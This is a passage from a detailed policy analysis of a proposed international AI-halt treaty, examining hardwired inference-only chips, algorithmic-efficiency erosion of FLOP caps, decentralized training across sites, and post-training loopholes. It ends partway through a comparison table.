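Inspectors would have much less to classify if chips could not train models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, and that manufacturers could also limit the chips to running approved models.

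In Mint, three members of the group described one version, which builds an approved model's architecture and weights into the chip's circuits. Because the weights are fixed, nobody can train a model on such a chip. Model-specific chips already exist, but few companies want them because a new frontier model soon makes them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove that drawback. But hardwiring would make mistakes harder to correct, because a developer who found a dangerous flaw could not retrain the model to remove it.

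This approach would suit a treaty because inspectors could examine chip designs and factories, and would have to judge the purpose of far fewer workloads. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible, since one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and relies on one German company for their mirrors.

The wording still has to define "impractical". Suppose a treaty permits chips that are a hundred times slower at training than an H100. A hundred thousand of them would equal 1,000 H100s and could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, if nothing else slowed them down, though they would be far too slow to train a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Requiring chips that accept only approved models would be stricter, provided nobody could break the lock.

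The plan also takes time. Manufacturers need to design and produce the new chips, and until these replace the old ones, governments have to register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody trains on them. Fithian says the tools for this are still in development, but estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, which would be hard to hide. That scale would help governments detect training of models beyond the current frontier, but it doesn't help them detect small runs and post-training, which are the reason to prefer a use-based definition.

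The group that wrote in Mint acknowledges that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. It also warns that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrain them. The group would permit internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. Officials would still need a definition of capabilities research to decide which training belongs in a preserve.

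When a standby treaty is activated, the chips in use will be the ones companies bought in the years before. Unless governments have already begun a switch to chips that cannot train models, the halt will have to begin with a rule about how ordinary chips are used, and it can rely on the hardware only later. Switching early would require chip buyers to give up the ability to train before any government had voted to stop training.

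## How fast better algorithms wear down a fixed number

As long as ordinary chips can train models, a halt treaty will probably need a FLOP limit somewhere in its text. The number stays the same while developers learn to do more with it. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A cap of C then permits, t years after signature, a model that would have needed this much at signature:

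C × g^t

With the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP and g = 3, that comes to 27 × 10^24, or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, after three years. Higher values of g make a large difference:

| g | Compute needed halves every | What a cap of 10^24 permits after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 11 months | 9.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
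| 10 | 3.6 months | 10^27 | 10^29 |
| 16 | 3 months | 4.1 × 10^27 | 10^30 |

William Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second, the run used at least 10^27 FLOP. A lawful run could match that after three years at g = 10, or a little over six years at g = 3.

Better algorithms wear down the lower limit too. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week. After 4.2 years if g is 3, or 1.7 years if g is 16, that week's work would achieve as much as a run of 10^24 FLOP did when the treaty was signed. Governments can lower the cap for the sites they monitor, but this doesn't restrict unmonitored clusters. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous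 model. It also rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but says governments could still, with difficulty, track down chips that have spread.

### Where the estimates come from

The usual figure of about 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a scaling law in which loss depends on the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

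loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues treated later models as if they had more parameters and data than they did, by an amount that grew exponentially with the year. They then fitted the growth rate to the results. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

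This method wrongly assumes that all laboratories had equally good software at any one time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the paper's authors, discusses the objection and concedes that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used capability in place of loss, measured with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that

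capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes made with the same recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

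The result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a g of 4, the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

By the same figures, models trained with a fixed amount of computation gain about 0.3 units of capability a year. GPT-5 is about 0.56 units ahead of GPT-4.5, so models trained exactly at an unchanged cap would improve by roughly that gap every two years. By the paper's conversion, a gain of 0.3 units triples the length of the tasks a model can complete.

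The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty. Scher combined Epoch's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each score level, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to measure how fast the requirement fell. The median across score levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using weights he chose himself was about 60-fold.

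As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

The individual lines behind these averages ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress*, a critic called this spread a sign that the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the computation from training to use.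 Scher agreed that benchmark tuning was an important limitation. He expected a rate of 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Much of what appeared in 2026 reuses this evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3 in its calculations and mentions an estimate of about 6 for modern models. The Epoch review's best guess is 10 when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. If the rate is constant and within that interval, efficiency will improve by a factor of 8 to 125,000 over three years.

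This uncertainty affects MIRI's own threshold. In explaining its choice of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI cited the threefold annual estimate, noted that newer data suggested much faster progress, and assumed that the agreement would take effect within one or two years. After two years of threefold annual gains, a run at the cap would achieve what had previously required nine times as much compute. At Scher's later estimate of twentyfold a year, the factor would be 400.

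### Matching an old model and building a better one

The figures of 3 and 60 differ partly because the studies measured different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less computation. People who forecast an intelligence explosion want to know how much the best models would improve if algorithms got better but computation stayed the same. That is harder to measure because it requires knowing what a developer could have achieved with an old method and far more chips than anyone used at the time.

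Matching an existing model is usually easier than reaching a capability first, because developers know that the capability is achievable and can train on the stronger model's outputs. The Epoch review cites DistilBERT, a compact copy of the early language model BERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3 percent of the computation. A study that counts only DistilBERT's training would record an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, although someone had to train BERT first.

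Catch-up matters to a halt treaty if a dangerous model already exists on activation day. Suppose governments activate the halt because of what GPT-6 Astra can do in cybersecurity. If training Astra took 10^27 FLOP, developers would need algorithms a thousand times more efficient to match it under the cap. That would take 2.5 years if efficiency grew 16-fold a year, or 6.3 years if it grew threefold. Since existing models stay in service during the halt, developers could also learn from Astra's outputs unless the treaty forbade it.

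If the drafters mainly fear a superintelligence that nobody has built, the catch-up rate overstates the erosion, because there is no stronger model to copy. So the table's figure of 10^30 FLOP for 16-fold progress over five years should not be taken literally. Runs under the cap could approach the best existing model at the catch-up rate, but developers would need discoveries of their own to go beyond it.

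Prices are an even worse guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites findings that the price of using a model with a given capability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and commercial pricing. Developers also train models with extra computation to make them cheaper to run, which lowers the price while using more of the FLOP that a treaty limits.

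### Gains that appear only in large runs

Some algorithmic improvements help larger training runs more than smaller ones. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the computation, and the combined saving was less than tenfold. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which was introduced in 2017 and is now used by most language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as modern transformers to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

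They extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the size of notable models in 2023, and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like steady invention may therefore have come from using a few existing methods in ever larger runs. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, as the Epoch review notes, so the extrapolation covers a factor of at least 10,000.

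If they are right, a fixed cap may erode more slowly than the headline estimates imply. Estimates that start in 2012 include the transformer's benefit, which grew as runs got larger. A treaty signed today would start from methods that already include the transformer, and its cap would stay at 10^24 FLOP, so only methods that do better than today's at that size would weaken it. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the comparison matters, using transformers that activate only part of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63 percent a year as runs get larger when measured against LSTMs, but they save a constant factor of two over an ordinary transformer, so the growth rate on that comparison is zero.

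Comparing old and new models trained with equal amounts of computation would therefore be more useful. The Epoch review compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From this pair, the review infers a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, though it cannot rule out that a larger model helped to train the newer one.

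In a controlled experiment, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains partly overlapped, and together they cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year. At that rate, after three years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit training equivalent to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. Patel and Han give reasons why the true rate should be higher. Some improvements help only large models, and the experiment left out synthetic data, unpublished methods and reinforcement learning. A drafter who relied on 1.57 would be assuming that none of this matters at 10^24 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the compute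 of the experiment's largest runs.

### Sudden advances

Progress is also less even than an annual average suggests. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues attributes a 60-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, equal to 3.7 years of progress at threefold a year. If a comparable method appeared shortly before activation, a model that had needed 6 × 10^25 a few months earlier could be trained under a cap of 10^24, on top of any gradual erosion.

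The historical average comes from a period with one such change, but a standby treaty may see none or two while it is dormant. If changes of this size arrive at random about once a decade, the chance of at least one during a three-year wait is about 26 percent. A drafter who allows only for the average will set the cap lower than necessary in most cases and far too high in the rest.

A treaty body might not notice the change in time. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm whose benefits grow with scale can look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small experiment. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months, but their method raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed. The method relies on test scores of new models, so it would miss an algorithm that a company had discovered but not yet used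 in a released model.

The measurements of algorithmic efficiency all come from models and methods of 2025 or earlier. Cotra and Denain found that loss at OpenAI has fallen 7.1 times faster since February 2026. This may mean that g has risen, but they did not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computation.

### Restricting the research

The MIRI draft deals with this by restricting the research itself. Article VIII prohibits work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify, and Scher and colleagues would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP against the list of approved techniques. MIRI would limit this list to algorithms that existed before the agreement took effect, so inspectors could flag anything newer as a sign of illegal research. *The Closing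 Window* says governments would probably need some such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

For a treaty that takes effect soon after signature, this could work reasonably well. A cap on computation might even help, because Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on scale could slow the discovery of better algorithms. But a standby treaty leaves research free until activation. Suppose that g is 6 during three dormant years and falls to 1.2 during a ten-year halt. The cap then permits

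10^24 × 6^3 × 1.2^10 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

Better algorithms would weaken the cap by a factor of 216 during the dormant years and by only about 6 during the halt itself. Together, these would leave the cap more than a thousand times weaker than the drafters intended, even though Article VIII would have worked almost perfectly.

Drafters could try to avoid this by limiting the list to techniques that existed at signature, which would keep approved runs about as capable as they had assumed. But if g were 6, a university that began a project three years later would need 216 times as much computation as the latest methods require, and its government might object before ratifying. Secret runs would not follow the list, and a week on 16 unmonitored H100s with the latest methods would be equivalent to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP with the methods known at signature. A list that includes everything known on activation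 day is easier to accept, but it offers no protection against what researchers discovered in the meantime.

Either date requires a record of which techniques existed by then, and companies keep their best methods secret. A developer could present a new discovery as an old trade secret, and inspectors could not disprove it. The parties could ask companies to deposit sealed, dated descriptions of their methods every few months while the treaty is dormant, to be opened only in a dispute. The descriptions would have to cover data as well as algorithms, since Patel and Han found that data contributed more than algorithms did, at least in small runs. MIRI also wants to restrict research on data, but this research is harder to list because filtering text is routine in any training project, and a better filter may look much like an ordinary one.

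Checking that research has stopped may also become harder during the wait. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, and notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that AI companies' staff grows by between almost 100 and 140 percent a year. At those rates, the companies would employ 8 to 14 times as many people after three years, though only some would be researchers. If AI systems can do the research by then, interviewing every human researcher could still miss most of the work.

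The parties could restrict research as soon as they sign, but then the treaty would no longer be dormant, and governments that would have signed because it required nothing of them yet would have a reason to stay out.

### Measuring the rate before activation

Governments could use the dormant years to find out how fast better algorithms are eroding their cap. The existing studies lack data mainly because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. A treaty in force could require companies to report it confidentially. The Epoch review and Patel and Han both call for controlled experiments in larger runs. The review also recommends studying how progress changes when researchers run short of computation, as they would under a halt.

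The most direct measurement would be to train a model at the cap every year with the latest methods, and see how much computation the methods of the signing date need to match it. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap costs a million dollars, so if g were 10, the matching run with the older methods would cost about ten million after one year, which governments could easily afford. Getting companies to contribute their best methods would be harder, and a company that wanted to keep a lenient cap could contribute mediocre ones to make progress look slow.

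An easier test is already possible. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 66 on the Artificial Analysis index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the most efficient model to score 65 would need around 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The critic who doubted his method predicted 3 × 10^23, which is still a 13-fold improvement. That year has now passed, so anyone can check these predictions by scoring the leading small models on the 2025 version of the index. If the most efficient model to reach 65 needed close to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that would support the old estimate that the compute needed to catch up falls threefold a year. A figure near 2 × 10^23 would support Scher's estimate of 20-fold.

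## Whether training spread over many sites escapes the definition

A FLOP limit applies to a training run, so a treaty needs a rule for which operations belong to the same run. This was easy when every large run took place in one building. Developers can now train one model at many sites that exchange data only occasionally, and if a treaty counts operations by building or network, one large run could count as dozens of small ones.

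### How distant sites train one model

In ordinary training, each chip works on a share of a batch of data, and the chips then combine their results before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that they have to update each other several times a second. Data centres have special cables for this, but household internet connections are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculated that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each update would take about eight days over a typical connection, and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

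Low-communication training gets around this by letting the sites work alone for longer. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, published in 2023, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps. The sites then compare how far their parameters have moved, average the changes, and continue from the same new copy. If θ stands for the shared parameters and θᵣ for those that site r has reached,

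new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

With α = 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. The inventors found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. Developers usually compress the updates as well.

The method still wastes some computation, because models that train apart drift apart, and averaging them loses part of what each has learned. Epoch AI cites experiments by Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so developers would need 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, n sites need more computation by a factor of

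1.5^(log₈ n)

That comes to about 1.8 for 20 sites and 6 for 10,000. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the same researchers' finding that the method beats ordinary training in some settings and works better as models grow. Because the evidence is unsettled, a treaty should count the operations the chips perform and give no discount for inefficiency. If the penalty is real, the limit will be slightly stricter for scattered runs, which does no harm.

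### The largest published runs

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens) | Share of the MIRI draft's 10^24 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |

The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 at up to 14 sites with eight H100s each. The sites worked for about 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were computing 82 percent of the time. Fifteen months later, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 percent for a model seven times as large, with sites working for 20 minutes and then exchanging updates for 70 seconds. The paper called this the largest collaborative run of its kind at the time, but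 Epoch AI puts the largest such runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so one of them may have used as much computation as Covenant-72B.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on the MMLU exam, against 65.6 percent for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as many tokens. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' data and training methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, so training across scattered sites had produced a model roughly equal to a good one from three years earlier.

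Epoch AI estimates that training runs spread over many sites have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At the end of 2025 they were still about a thousand times smaller than the largest runs, and at those rates they would take five and a half years to catch up. Growth between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B was slower, at eightfold in total or roughly fivefold a year, though two runs are too few to show a trend.

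To estimate how large training runs spread over many sites could get, Epoch AI looked at other projects that pool computers. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Bitcoin mining uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that scattered runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, but probably won't catch up with the frontier this decade. That is reassuring for a law that covers only frontier models, but much less so for a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a network the size of Folding@home could exceed twentyfold in a hundred days.

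### The MIRI draft's cluster definition

The MIRI draft has a separate rule for hardware. Governments must bring every "covered chip cluster" into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if its chips total more than 16 H100-equivalents and meet at least one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, the links between machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or the chips are "networked to perform workloads together".

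The size limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The two-year figure assumes that each set of 16 works alone. Ten sets working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days.

The limit of 25 Gbit/s does not prevent training from being spread over many sites. Scher and colleagues chose it because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so it spares ordinary users. But Lidin and colleagues assumed download speeds of at most 0.5 Gbit/s, and *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model with 107 billion parameters over a network of 1 Gbit/s. The US executive order of 2023 had the same weakness. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it required cloud companies to report large clusters only if their internal network exceeded 100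 Gbit/s.

The condition about performing workloads together closes the gap in law, because it applies at any distance and connection speed. Each INTELLECT-1 site had eight H100s, half the permitted 16, but together the sites had 112 and would have formed a covered cluster under this condition. The participants in Covenant-72B would have been covered even without it, because each had at least eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips, and eight B200s are equal to about 18 H100s.

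The draft defines a covered cluster as "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit. Read literally, this covers any 17 H100s in the same country, even if they have nothing to do with each other. A tribunal would probably reject that reading because it makes the three conditions pointless, but a government looking for a pretext to accuse a rival could rely on it. Deleting "set of AI chips or" would solve the problem.

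Finding out which chips are working together is much harder than writing the rule. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but whether a small set belongs to a larger cluster depends on what other people's chips are doing elsewhere. Membership can also change quickly. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, joining and leaving as they liked, with about 17 contributing at any one time. Under the draft, governments would update their registers of clusters every 90 days, but many members could change in that time. Governments would not have to keep a register of chips outside covered clusters, only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a later paper also from MIRI, Rahman (2026) judged the 16-chip limit insufficient alone and proposed adding a memory limit and a system for tracking chips.

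### Adding up a run across sites and owners

Under Article IV of the draft, each government must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from conducting a run above the limit. If companies in five countries each contribute 3 × 10^23 FLOP to the same model, the total is 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is illegal. But each company can say that its own run was less than a third of the limit, and each government can say that nothing illegal happened on its territory.

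The treaty should therefore count operations by model. A suitable clause would define the size of a run as the sum of all operations that contributed to the model's parameters, regardless of site, owner or country. This total should not depend on how often the sites communicate. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates every 100 steps and Covenant-72B's every 30, and no interval marks the point at which one run becomes several.

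Contributions that the organisers reject should count too. In an average round of Covenant-72B, about 24 participants submitted updates and the organisers' software used 17. If the published token count includes only the accepted work, the full total is about 40 percent higher, or nearly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Sites that only generate attempts for reinforcement learning should also count. For INTELLECT-2, a later model from Prime Intellect, these sites used about four times as much compute as those updating the parameters, according to Epoch AI, so counting only the updates would leave out about four-fifths of the compute.

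Counting by model also means that a cloud company's records for one data centre cannot prove that a customer complied. A customer who uses less than 10^24 FLOP there may still have broken the ban by using other data centres as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that each company's records cover only that company, and that privately owned chips are not covered at all. The treaty body would have to combine the companies' records. One way to do this is to give every run above 10^22 FLOP a registration number before it starts, and require each site to report its operations under that number. This would work well for companies that want to comply, and it would let inspectors in one country check a total that includes work in another.

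Someone also has to be responsible for the total. A rule that assigns responsibility to whoever holds the final parameters, since that person benefits from the run, could punish a violation but not prevent one, because nobody holds them until training has finished. The rule would also make anyone who downloads Covenant-72B's parameters responsible for that run, because its organisers published them. In other methods that Epoch AI describes, each site stores only part of the model, and possibly no participant has the whole, in which case nobody would be responsible.

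It would be better to make the organiser responsible, meaning whoever decides the model's design and how the sites combine their work, because the organiser knows the planned total and can report it in advance. Participants should also be liable if they knew, or could easily have found out, that the whole run was above the limit. Covenant-72B's organisers kept a few more participants active than they needed, so that others could quickly replace anyone who left. If one government ordered its residents to stop on activation day, a run organised this way would continue elsewhere. The treaty should therefore require the organiser's government to end the run, and every other government to stop contributions from its territory as soon as the treaty body announces the registration number.

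Lowering the permitted cluster size would help less than it seems. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later limit. That would double the time a single set needs to reach 10^24 FLOP, from two years to four, but a group could compensate by using twice as many sets. The lower limit would also increase the burden on everyone else. A university laboratory with two ordinary eight-chip servers, which the present limit just permits, would have to move them into a monitored facility. Governments would also have to find much smaller installations. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. *The Closing Window* warns that a lower limit would make tracking more intrusive, and suggests first trying a memory limit, which would restrict the size of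 the model that a small site can hold.

### Whether size keeps these runs visible

A frontier developer has little reason to use thousands of small sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run in which a company connects about a dozen of its own data centres over thousands of kilometres because no single place can supply 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts before they resort to this. Governments could easily find any of these data centres, and would only need a rule that adds up the computation done across them.

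Frontier training at small sites would also be hard to overlook. William Fithian estimated that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months. If Epoch AI's extrapolation is right, the same training at 10,000 small sites would take six times as much computation, or 600,000 chips for the same period. If each chip is equal to an H100, they would cost about $19 billion at 2025 prices and make up nearly 4 percent of the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Chip sellers, electricity companies and intelligence agencies would have a chance to notice.

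This argument is persuasive for runs of Astra's size, but it does not apply to the limits in the MIRI draft. About 100 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in four months. That many chips is less than a thousandth of one percent of the world's supply, and buying them attracts little attention. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, so fewer of the dangerous runs will be easy to notice by the time governments activate the treaty.

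A treaty with a low limit therefore depends on knowing who owns the chips, including those in small sets, so governments would have to start registering owners while the treaty is dormant. *The Closing Window* says the wide spread of AI hardware may be irreversible. If chips are sold for years without any record, a treaty body that gains the power to track them only when the treaty is activated may never find them all.

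## Whether further training of existing models escapes the definition

A ban on new large runs still lets developers use and improve the strongest models that exist when the halt takes effect. They can fine-tune a model, train it with reinforcement learning, or distil a stronger model into it. These methods count as training, but they can take far less computation than pre-training. Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and let the model use more computation on each answer, which is ordinary use rather than training.

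### Why GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, although it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they found ways to train models to reason at length, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

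Epoch AI estimates that developers using these methods can reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The estimate is rough because it is based on limited data and varies with the benchmark, but it is within the fivefold to twentyfold range that Heim and Koessler cited for post-training.

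tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* extrapolated from eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted from its tenfold increase in pre-training over GPT-4. But Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the new post-training because this would have taken too many experiments and too much time while competitors were ahead.

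That decision matters because when a halt takes effect, companies may hold large pre-trained models that nobody has yet post-trained thoroughly, and a few million dollars of computation could make them much better. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the $2 million in Epoch AI's example buys about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. A treaty that banned only new pre-training above 10^24 FLOP would permit that much post-training. The MIRI draft would prohibit it, because it sets a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP.

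Post-training may also no longer be a small part of training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, after which growth would be much more expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. William Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, at least 10^27 FLOP at the chip speed assumed earlier, fits that forecast.

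### What the cheaper methods cost

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training an existing base model on problems whose answers software could check. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from about 16 percent to more than 70. The training took about 101,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, and cost about $200,000.

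At 10^15 operations per second, that comes to 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, over the MIRI limit. But chips usually run less efficiently when a model writes out attempts than when it learns from them, so the real total could be considerably lower. Whether the limit covers this run could depend on how inspectors measure the attempts.

Fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs can take even less compute. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each with reasoning written out by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On the same competition, the model went from solving 8 of the 30 problems to 15. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the gain was in mathematics, but at the same chip speed the training took only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, a four-thousandth of the MIRI limit. It also used only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that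 the draft leaves unmonitored.

A lower FLOP limit would not solve this, because a limit low enough to cover that run would cover almost any fine-tuning. New York legislators tried regulating the method instead. Their RAISE Act originally covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). At MIRI's price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have missed most distillation. It also defined distillation as training a smaller model, so a company that used one model to teach another of the same size could have argued that the clause didn't apply. The legislature removed the clause when it brought the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI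 Compute* points out that regulators who rely on self-reported totals also have no independent way to detect distillation or fine-tuning used to get around a threshold.

Limits on training do not cover extra computation when a model is used. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning whenever it was about to stop, and it solved 17 problems instead of 15 without any change to its parameters. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could already cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control its use too, which would require more invasive measures than their draft contains. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes prompting and anything else that does not change parameters.

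A definition can also cover too much. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, an earlier California bill defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, or building it into other software. A halt that prohibited all of this would stop most companies from using AI in their products. It would be more sensible to leave use legal and halt training earlier, before any model is dangerous when given good tools and plenty of time to reason.

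### Three rules applied to one run

The MIRI draft, the EU guidelines and California's SB 53 treat further training very differently. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and someone now trains it further with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1 percent of the original compute and costs about $5 million at MIRI's price.

| Rule | The original developer does it | Another company does it |
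|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: no post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited, at fifty times the limit | Prohibited |
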